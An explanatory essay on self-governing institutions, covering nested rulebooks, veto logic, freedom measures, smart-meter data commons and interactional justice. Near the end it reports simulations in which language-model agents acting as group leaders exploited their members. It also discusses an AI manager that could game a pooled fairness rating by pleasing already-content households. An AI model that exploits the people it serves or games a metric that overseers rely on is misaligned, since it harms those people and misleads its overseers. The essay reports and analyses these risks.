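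The port survived, though, with 42 inshore boats in the 1970s and 40 in 2012. The collapse was in cod and similar fish, and lobster's share of fishers' income rose from 40% to 82%. The loss of the cod still counts in Ostrom's favour, because inshore fishers had worried in the late 1980s that catches were too high, and the federal department responded too late. So the Canadian case is good evidence that ignoring a group's rules weakens those rules, but weaker evidence that it ruins the group.

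Barnett and Anderies also looked at Maine, where the authorities did recognise the lobster fishers' right to make rules. Recognition protected the fishers as a group from outsiders, and they have far more influence there. But the boat captains who hold the licences have used that influence to consolidate their own access and power, and crew members have little part in the decisions.

### Clashes above and below

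In *Rule conflicts in holonic institutions*, Jiang, Pitt and Diaconescu (2015) distinguish external conflicts, between a holonic institution's rules and those of the larger institution containing it, from internal conflicts, between its rules and those of its individual members. They argue that every institution must be able to detect and resolve both, and offer a preliminary formalisation in the Event Calculus.

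In the energy neighbourhood, an external conflict would arise if the district required every house to contribute to a cut in power, because the turn-taking rule spares house B. An internal conflict would arise if the neighbourhood stopped all car charging at six but the owner of house A had programmed the car to charge until seven.

A rule that punishes a third offence with execution conflicts both with the law of the land and, presumably, with the interests of any member who has already offended twice. That member would welcome outside interference, which is a good reason not to read the seventh principle as a ban on it.

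### Empowerment plus entitlement

Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu define the right to self-organise as empowerment plus entitlement. They adapted the idea from earlier work on voting. The right to vote combines the power to cast a vote with someone's obligation to count it correctly and announce the true result.

Empowerment means that:

- the inner institution has the institutionalised power to run its own affairs, including who belongs, who takes part in decisions and which rules apply;
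- nobody in the outer institution has the power to object when it uses that power properly;
- anyone in the outer institution who misuses a power against it faces a sanction.

Entitlement means that:

- the inner institution has representatives in the outer one's assemblies;
- the outer institution provides an appeals procedure for disputes that the inner one cannot settle;
- the inner institution has access to the "machinery" of self-organisation.

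The entitlements are meant to compensate the group for accepting that some rulebooks are off limits. They are less developed than the limits themselves. For representation, Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu would reuse the kind of rules they already had for participation within one institution. For appeals, they point to earlier formal work on dispute resolution and to the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a real example. They leave the "machinery" abstract but suggest that it probably includes freedom of speech and assembly.

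### First an objection, then a veto

The new logic concerns the outer institution's power to object. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu revised it between the 2016 workshop and the final version, which appeared in a volume edited by Cranefield, Mahmoud and colleagues (2017), *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Agent Systems XII*. The final version gives the outer institution two officers, a monitor and a head (the workshop version calls the head a "franchiser"). In words, the rules are:

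- The monitor has the power to object to a setting, meaning one complete choice of the inner institution's rules. The objection succeeds only if the inner institution is using that setting and the outer one prohibits it. If the setting is allowed, the objection fails and the monitor incurs a sanction.
- The head has the power to veto a setting at any time, but has permission only after a successful objection. A veto without permission brings a sanction.

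Here is how this could play out if the energy neighbourhood adopted the penalties from the opening example and the district prohibited execution.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neighbourhood makes execution its third penalty | The rule stands for now |
| 2 | The district's monitor objects | The objection succeeds |
| 3 | The district's head vetoes the rule | The head had permission, so there is no sanction |
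| 4 | The neighbourhood chooses a month's suspension instead, which the district allows | The rule stands |
| 5 | The monitor objects to the suspension | The objection fails, and the monitor incurs a sanction |
| 6 | The head vetoes the suspension | The head incurs a sanction |

If the head had vetoed execution before the monitor objected, the head would have incurred a sanction, even though the district prohibits execution. If nobody ever objected, the rule would stand. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu chose this deliberately because they like the flexibility of tolerating a prohibited rule that bothers no one. They follow Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings, which allows anything unless someone objects. That seems sensible when a meeting runs late, but less so for an execution, which could go ahead because a single monitor was inattentive.

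The formula in the workshop version gives the monitor no power to object to an allowed setting, so there is no need to penalise it for trying. The sentence explaining the formula mistakenly reverses the condition, giving the monitor this power when the setting is "not prohibited". The final version dropped that sentence.

The final version has no rule for what a veto does to the inner institution's rulebook, and no rule that ends an objection. In the Event Calculus, a fact holds until some event ends it, so if the district lifted its ban on a setting, the head could still veto that setting based on an old objection. An engineer could fix both gaps with a line or two of logic.

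The wrongful veto at time 6 is more serious. The head had the power to veto the suspension but not permission to use it. If such a veto still takes effect, as a wrongful expulsion did in the earlier logic, a head willing to pay the fines can cancel one lawful rule after another. The obvious remedy is to give the head the power to veto only after an objection succeeds, so that any other veto is void.

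### How much freedom is enough?

This leaves open how many settings the outer institution may prohibit. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu propose three measures, all based on the specification space of possible settings. They add a distance between settings, so the outer institution can limit how far the group moves in one change as well as where it may end up.

Suppose the neighbourhood has three rules to decide. The penalty for repeat offenders can be a fine, suspension or execution. The method for sharing a power cut can be proportional, by turns or by lottery. Votes can need a simple majority or two thirds. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 settings, and a ban on execution leaves 12. Let the distance between two settings be the number of rules on which they differ. The measures are then:

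- **Tolerance**, the share of all settings that the outer institution allows. Here it is 12/18, or two thirds.
- **Total freedom**, the sum of the distances between all pairs of allowed settings, counting each pair in both directions. There are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs if each setting is also paired with itself. Of these, 72 differ in the penalty, 96 in the sharing method and 72 in the voting rule, so the total is 240.
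- **Reach**, the average number of settings available in one move. If a move can change only one rule, the neighbourhood can keep its current setting or switch to one other penalty, two other sharing methods or one other voting rule, which makes five. (The published formula counts only distances strictly below the limit, so the limit here would have to be 2.)

A good measure should not change much when the group gains a choice that nobody cares about, such as whether to print its notices in blue or green.

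| | No ban | Execution banned | Execution banned, ink colour added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed settings | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 24 of 36 |
| Tolerance | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total freedom | 594 | 240 | 1,248 |
| Reach | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Total freedom fails badly, because by this measure the neighbourhood is more than twice as free with a ban and a choice of ink as it was with no ban. Reach does better, but the choice of ink still exactly offsets the lost penalty. The choice of ink doesn't affect tolerance, but listing similar penalties separately can inflate it. If the penalty rule listed fines of 5 euros and 6 euros as separate options, tolerance would rise from 2/3 to 3/4.

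Reach captures something the other two measures miss. Suppose a group has two rules, each with two options, and its outer institution allows only two of the four combinations. If the group may change only one rule at a time, it can switch between the allowed combinations when they differ in one rule, but not when they differ in both. Tolerance is one half in either case. Total freedom is 4 for the group that is stuck and 2 for the group that can switch, though the stuck group should score lower.

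The three measures also don't depend on what the options are. If the district banned fines instead of execution, every number in the example would stay the same, but the members would lose a penalty they might actually use.

Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu came to doubt that counting would be enough. They think what matters is how much members value having particular settings available and being able to move between them. This may be hard to find out by asking, because a setting may matter only for its effects, and members may not see the connection. For instance, a group might not care about the voting rule until a narrow majority takes away something it does care about. They suggest using interactional justice, in which members' individual judgements of fairness feed into a collective one.

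### Who checks the outer institution?

The axioms specify what an officer may do about a prohibited setting, but not who decides what to prohibit or on what grounds. The entitlement to representation helps a little, since the neighbourhood's delegates could vote against a ban in the district assembly, but the other neighbourhoods can outvote them. The appeals procedure is meant for disputes within the neighbourhood, and the district provides it, so the district would be judging its own case in a dispute over its ban.

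Enforcing sanctions against officers is also a problem. The logic records a sanction as soon as an officer oversteps, but somebody has to collect the fine. The final version of the paper outlines a simulation in which the head of each institution imposes sanctions, so a head who vetoed a lawful rule would be responsible for punishing themselves.

In the same design, the prohibitions are given at the start, and the members of each inner institution vote on its settings at every step. When the seventh principle is switched on, the outer institution's officers face sanctions for unjustified objections and vetoes. When it is switched off, the outer head dictates every inner institution's settings. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu expected that inner institutions with no right to self-organise would not last, and that those nobody could constrain would become undemocratic or unmanageable. The design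 has no separate condition for testing the second prediction, although a run with no prohibitions would come close. They published no results from the design.

King's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Governing Governance* (2016), addresses how to work out whether a lower-level rule breaks a higher-level one, a step that these axioms take for granted. This is difficult because higher-level rules tend to be abstract. A charter may protect private life, while a regulation specifies which records phone companies must keep. King connects the two levels with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". If storing the records counts as interfering with private life, a program can infer that the regulation conflicts with the charter. It can also look for the smallest set of changes that would remove the conflict, so that the result stays close to what the rule's designers wanted. King, De Vos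 and colleagues developed the checking further in *Automated multi-level governance compliance checking* (2017).

King's main case has three levels: the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive, and the British regulations that implemented the directive. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive because it violated the Charter. Britain had done what the outer institution required, and the outer institution was at fault. In a holarchy, a court could likewise enforce a region's rule against districts banning too much. But the region might also ban too much, and at the top there is no larger institution to check for this. King's method also checks only whether lower rules respect higher ones, so it would not flag a higher rule for leaving the lower level too little choice.

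Another possible check is the threat to leave. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu allow for it in their simulation design, where a member that dislikes an institution's regulations can quit. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied how well this threat works on leaders. Their model has no inner rulebooks or vetoes, so it does not test the holonic design, but the incentive is similar. Agents can save money by joining a group that splits a fixed cost, but they give up control to a leader, who can exploit them for private gain. When a member leaves a group of m members with a fixed cost κ, everyone else's share, including the leader's, rises by κ/(m(m − 1)). This increase shrinks quickly as the group grows, so leaders of large groups have little reason to care whether any one member stays. With the experiment's values, joining was worthwhile in groups of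 three or more, but the threat of leaving could restrain a leader only in groups of up to seven.

The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Exploited members always left at the next opportunity. Even so, leaders took 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents started independent. When the agents all started under one leader, leaders took 104%, so the other members would have been better off alone. Several groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing, exploiting their members and breaking up.

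Members' departures did not hurt leaders much, because leaders could often find replacements. Given the same 1,988 decisions as a leader, a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, began new exploitation in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations mostly focused on new or returning members replacing anyone who left, while Luna's focused on the lasting harm of losing people. A district would have trouble replacing an entire neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood's threat to leave is stronger, but it can hardly make that threat if the district owns the only cable.

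## The smart meter and control of shared data

Whoever controls the electricity meters has power over each house, much as a district that owns the only cable has power over its neighbourhoods. A smart meter records how much electricity a house uses, sends the readings to a central system and receives messages back. A neighbourhood needs these readings to share out a cut of six kilowatts, so it matters who can see them and what those people may do with them.

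### A meter the household does not control

Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, compared the smart meter with the smartphone. People choose to have a phone, usually own it, and sometimes get a service in return for their data. Outsiders can also write apps for it that its maker never imagined. Pitt and Diaconescu complained that the government mandates the smart meter and an outside organisation controls it. The household doesn't own the meter, and nobody can build on it because it has no open programming interface. Any intelligence the system has is not used to benefit the person whose behaviour it records.

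Pitt and Diaconescu saw two ways to run a grid with smart meters. One is central control, in which the customer is mainly a source of revenue. They preferred the other, in which the meters are connected to each other and the community decides how to share the available energy.

The evidence for the complaint is uneven. Pitt and Diaconescu described the resistance to smart meters as anecdotal, and gave no figures for their claim that the European roll-out did more to preserve an old business model than to cut emissions. "Can't opt out" is too strong for some countries, since British households can refuse a smart meter. But the point about building on the meter holds regardless of the grid companies' motives.

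Under the EU's 2019 Electricity Directive, households with newer smart meters can get their own consumption data at no extra cost, including near-real-time readings, and can let a company of their choice use it. A 2024 amendment also gives households the right to share renewable electricity with each other, for example from a solar roof they own together. These rights address part of the complaint, but neither gives the households on a street joint control over their combined readings, which is closer to what Pitt and Diaconescu wanted.

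### Energy and knowledge as two commons

A house with solar panels and a smart meter contributes spare power to the shared battery and meter readings to a pool of data, from which someone can extract knowledge such as a forecast of tonight's peak. Pitt and Diaconescu called the pool of data a knowledge commons and proposed separate self-governing institutions for the battery and the data. In their 2014 chapter, they had already suggested something similar for phones that report traffic conditions, because the people who generate such data often aren't the ones who benefit most from it.

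Some of the data comes from activity the household never notices. Fridges can coordinate their compressors without notifying the household, and a washing machine can schedule its own run once its owner has set a deadline. The system needs people to step in only when there is a risk of overload.

Pitt and Diaconescu described five roles in a knowledge commons. Initiators set it up, gatherers supply information, evaluators check it, analysts draw conclusions, and consumers use the results. One person can hold several roles. In the arrangement they objected to, the household is little more than a gatherer.

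They listed methods for applying Ostrom's first six principles to a community energy scheme and argued that the same principles could govern the data. The last column below is an invented illustration.

| Principle | Method for energy | Possible rule for data |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Access control and assigned roles | A list of who may see the readings |
| Congruence | Sharing by legitimate claims | Houses that supply readings get the forecasts |
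| Collective choice | Voting | Members vote before a company gets access |
| Monitoring | Smart meters that recognise events | A log of who looked at what |
| Graduated sanctions | Structured argument | A warning, then loss of access |
| Conflict resolution | Alternatives to going to court | A panel of neighbours hears complaints |

The parallel has a weak point that Pitt and Diaconescu did not discuss. A unit of energy is gone once a house uses it, but any number of people can copy a meter reading. The knowledge commons therefore can't run out, but people may stop contributing, one party may keep the data from everyone else, or the readings may reveal when a house is empty. Expulsion may also be a weaker penalty, because an expelled household can no longer draw on the battery, while an expelled analyst may still have copies of the data. A data institution therefore depends more on deciding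 carefully who gets access.

The two pools also depend on each other. The turn-taking rule for power cuts needs a record of what each house has given up this month. Whoever keeps that record can influence whose turn comes next, even if the members wrote the rule themselves.

### Three processes from Athens

To connect the two institutions, Pitt and Diaconescu took three processes from *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008) by Josiah Ober, a Stanford political scientist who studies ancient Athens. Ober argued that democratic Athens outperformed rival city-states of similar size and resources because its citizens were better at acting together, partly thanks to how they organised useful knowledge.

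Knowledge aggregation brings together what individuals know so that the group can decide well. People need a reason to speak up, which can be reputation rather than money, and an easy way to communicate. The group also has to separate true and relevant information from the rest. In an energy neighbourhood, an electrician might know that the battery holds less charge in frost. If members can see the figures behind a proposal, the electrician can notice that they ignore this and get credit for correcting them.

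Knowledge alignment helps people carry out a decision together. They can copy whoever acts first, follow someone better informed, or follow a rule because they expect others to follow it. They can also make a visible commitment, as an Athenian did by turning up for battle in armour. Transparency is essential because a commitment reassures others only if they can see it. A household will be more willing to turn down its heating if it can see that the total for the street is falling.

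Knowledge codification means recording what worked. The Athenians wrote laws and decrees that were stable enough to plan around but could still be amended. If the neighbourhood's rules are public, a member can check an officer's decision against them. The written rules guide the next round of decisions, and members can change the rules through aggregation and alignment.

Only adult male citizens could take part in Athenian politics, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together made up most of the adult population. Pitt and Diaconescu presented the Athenian model as open and inclusive without mentioning this. Slavery also weakens their historical argument. Slaves worked the silver mines that helped pay for the Athenian fleet, so the city's success was not due to good knowledge management alone.

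A smart-meter scheme could repeat the Athenian exclusion on a smaller scale. If only account holders can vote, a lodger produces data every day but has no say in its use. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) raised the general problem in *Self-governing systems*, though not in connection with Athens. They noted that it is circular for citizens to define who counts as a citizen, and that those excluded may suffer as a result.

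*Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* reports a later test of the Athenian processes, in which they helped a system satisfy shared values, distribute power fairly and apply some common sense when members broke rules.

### How technology can hide power

Rules that members can change are also open to abuse. Pitt, Ober and Diaconescu (2017), in *Knowledge management processes and design principles for self-governing socio-technical systems*, described this as a dilemma. A group needs enough freedom to adapt its rules, but enough restriction to stop a few members from taking over the system and running it for their own benefit. They proposed adding transparent knowledge processes, inspired by Athens, to institutions like Ostrom's.

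Self-determination can fail when a clique takes over the collective choice that Ostrom's third principle calls for, a tendency that the sociologist Robert Michels called the iron law of oligarchy. It can also fail when an outside authority narrows the choices that the seventh principle protects. A meter company could do this without formally banning anything. If its meters reported only daily totals, the street's residents could not enforce a rule about use between six and eight in the evening.

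In *Technological Impacts in Socio-Technical Communities*, Diaconescu and Pitt (2017) examined how technology can make such control harder to see. They called power legitimate when people use it for the collective goals for which they received it, and illegitimate when they divert it to their own benefit. They counted control over information and over technology as forms of power, alongside political and economic power.

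Complexity can hide these kinds of power. Diaconescu and Pitt pointed out that as systems grow more complex, it becomes hard to tell whether designers, users or decision-makers were responsible for an outcome. If a car fails to charge overnight, the cause could be the district's limit, the neighbourhood's rule or the charger's software. An owner who can't find out doesn't know where to complain or which rule to vote against. Private companies make this worse when they keep the workings of their systems secret.

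Diaconescu and Pitt also feared a vicious circle in which users who understand less take less part in governing the system and become more dependent on it, while the technology's owners gain power. They gave examples to support this but did not measure it. They also borrowed five questions that the British politician Tony Benn put to people in power, the last of which was "How do we get rid of you?" Residents of a street usually have no vote on who writes the meter's software, even though they can vote out their treasurer.

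Diaconescu and Pitt proposed three defences: transparency that people can understand, responsible participation, and visible effects from taking part. They suggested open-source software, decentralised systems and more local control, introduced in small steps so that people can respond to side effects. They acknowledged that decentralisation offers only partial protection, because resources and authority have become concentrated even in Wikipedia and some digital currencies.

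### Five households rate their treatment

Even if everyone can read the rules and the data, some members may feel that the institution treats them badly. In sociology, interactional justice is how far an institution treats the people its decisions affect with dignity and respect. Organisation theorists divide it into how decision-makers treat people and how well they explain their decisions.

Pitt and Diaconescu turned the idea into a three-step process in which each member judges its own treatment, the members pool their judgements, and they use a bad result as a reason to change the rules.

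Suppose five households share a battery, and the biggest contributors of solar power get served first. Each household rates its treatment from 0 to 1. The two with sunny roofs each give 0.9, the two with shaded roofs each give 0.3, and the fifth gives 0.6. The households have agreed to change the rule if the pooled rating falls below 0.65.

| Household | Rating | Equal weight | Influence weight |
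|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny roof 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sunny roof 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partly shaded roof | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shaded roof 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shaded roof 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Pooled rating** | | **0.60** | **0.72** |

The five ratings trigger reform with equal weights, because the result is below the threshold, but not with the influence weights. Even if both households with shaded roofs lowered their ratings to 0, the result with the influence weights would be 0.66, so they could not trigger reform on their own.

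An article on algorithmic reflexive governance in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020) describes a simulated version of this kind of system in more detail. Each agent formed an opinion about fairness from its own measures, such as satisfaction, and from contact with its neighbours. The opinions then spread through a social network, and the agents updated them. Unequal influence can easily arise in such a system because a well-connected agent can sway the result more than an isolated one.

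The spread of opinions can leave unhappy households outvoted, and it can also hide their unhappiness. If every household in the example adopted the influence-weighted average as its new opinion, all five would report 0.72. Anyone who looked only at the final opinions would think nobody was unhappy.

Equal weights are only a partial remedy. If four households give 0.9 and the fifth gives 0.1, the plain mean is 0.74, which doesn't trigger a rule change. The group could add a second trigger, such as a review whenever any household gives less than 0.4. A household could then exaggerate to force a review, but a review is less disruptive than an automatic rule change.

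In a seminar at the University of Otago, Pitt (2017) presented early simulation results for sharing a scarce resource. A system that pooled opinions was "rule-quasi-stable", while the same system using only individual measures collapsed. The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called a system quasi-stable if, after a disruption, it settles into a new stable arrangement instead of returning to the old one. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for a society that reforms its institutions when changed circumstances make them unjust. Pitt's result supports pooling, but it doesn't compare equal with unequal influence. A quasi-stable group can also move from one stable set of rules to the next while the same two households lose under each.

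### What makes the rules legitimate

Together, these ideas suggest that an institution is legitimate if its members take part in making the rules, hear the reasons for decisions and feel fairly treated, though Pitt and Diaconescu did not put it this way. Their smart-meter paper never uses "legitimacy", and "legitimate" appears only in "legitimate claims", a phrase from Rescher's theory of fair shares. In the magazine article, "legitimate" describes power, and in the 2025 paper it describes consent and dissent.

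Some of the three conditions can hold while others fail. All five households may have voted on the battery rule and understood the reasons for it, yet two may still feel badly treated. A household may also feel well treated because it doesn't know that someone is selling its readings. Its rating of 0.9 would then be weak evidence of how the institution treats it.

Giving reasons is the least developed part of Pitt and Diaconescu's account. The organisation theorists treated the explanations an institution gives its members as half of interactional justice. In Pitt and Diaconescu's version, the members instead communicate with each other about how they are treated, and none of the three steps requires the institution to explain anything.

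### The warnings from 2014

In their 2014 chapter, Pitt and Diaconescu had already warned that fatigue was one of several risks of governing through software. When rules are quick and easy to change, people may feel that they have to keep renegotiating them. Interactional justice could add to the problem. If the five households' pooled rating hovers around 0.65, a monthly check might repeatedly reopen the battery rule. A minimum period between changes would give everyone a rest, but badly treated households would wait longer for a change.

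Pitt and Diaconescu also asked how easily outsiders could hijack such a system. In a street with smart meters, the outsider could be the company that maintains the system or a criminal who breaks into it. Open rules and regular votes offer little protection if someone can alter the readings that members use to make decisions.

Another open question was whether the majority's opinion is always best for the community. This question raises doubts about the chapter's own proposal for a layer of software that would make outcomes reflect what the majority sees as its best interests. In a later talk, Pitt described simulations of "basic democracy", a set of rules for participation and decision-making that comes before any commitment to justice or rights. In the simulations, these rules reduced the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and tyranny by the majority.

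A majority can also simply be mistaken. The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article includes a procedure by Ober for combining expert judgement with the preferences of citizens. The institution chooses the relevant fields and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Experts in each field vote on the options, and an option's score is

score = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + … + w_kp_k,

where p_i is the share of experts in field i who support it and w_i is that field's weight. The decision-making body then uses the scores to choose a policy.

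Suppose a street is deciding whether to buy a larger battery or keep the old one. 70% of the engineers support the larger battery, but only 20% of the finance experts do. If engineering has a weight of 0.7 and finance 0.3, the larger battery scores 0.55 and beats the old one. If the two fields have equal weights, it scores 0.45 and loses. The procedure can bring in knowledge that most residents lack, but whoever sets the weights may decide the outcome.

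### When the system includes AI

In August 2025, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, without Diaconescu, extended this line of work to self-governing systems that include AI. They expect AI to take on advisory, supervisory and administrative roles, with people and AI jointly making the rules that govern them. Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no new experiment.

In one of their examples, an AI system that has to save energy in a shared office turns off the lights and heating, and the workers turn them back on. The conflict might be manageable if the AI works for the people in the office, but the AI might instead be acting for someone outside. That is the same complaint people had about the smart meter, except that this device can make decisions as well as collect readings. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober argue that human values should take priority as long as AI systems are not persons. They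 also discuss rights to an explanation and to a human decision, which would make giving reasons a firmer requirement than it was in the three-step process.

Pitt and Diaconescu call consent legitimate if it is informed, meaningful and revocable. For a smart meter, this would mean that a household knows what its readings reveal, has a real part in the scheme, gets something back, and can leave when it wants. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because few households can do without the grid, and one that leaves cannot easily recall data that others have copied.

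Pitt, Mertzani and Ober also warn that a measure can lose its meaning once it becomes a target. This could happen to the five households' fairness rating if an AI manager had to keep it high. With the influence weights, raising a shaded-roof household's rating by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the pooled result, while the same increase for a sunny-roof household adds 0.03, so the manager could raise the result three times as much by pleasing a household that was already content.
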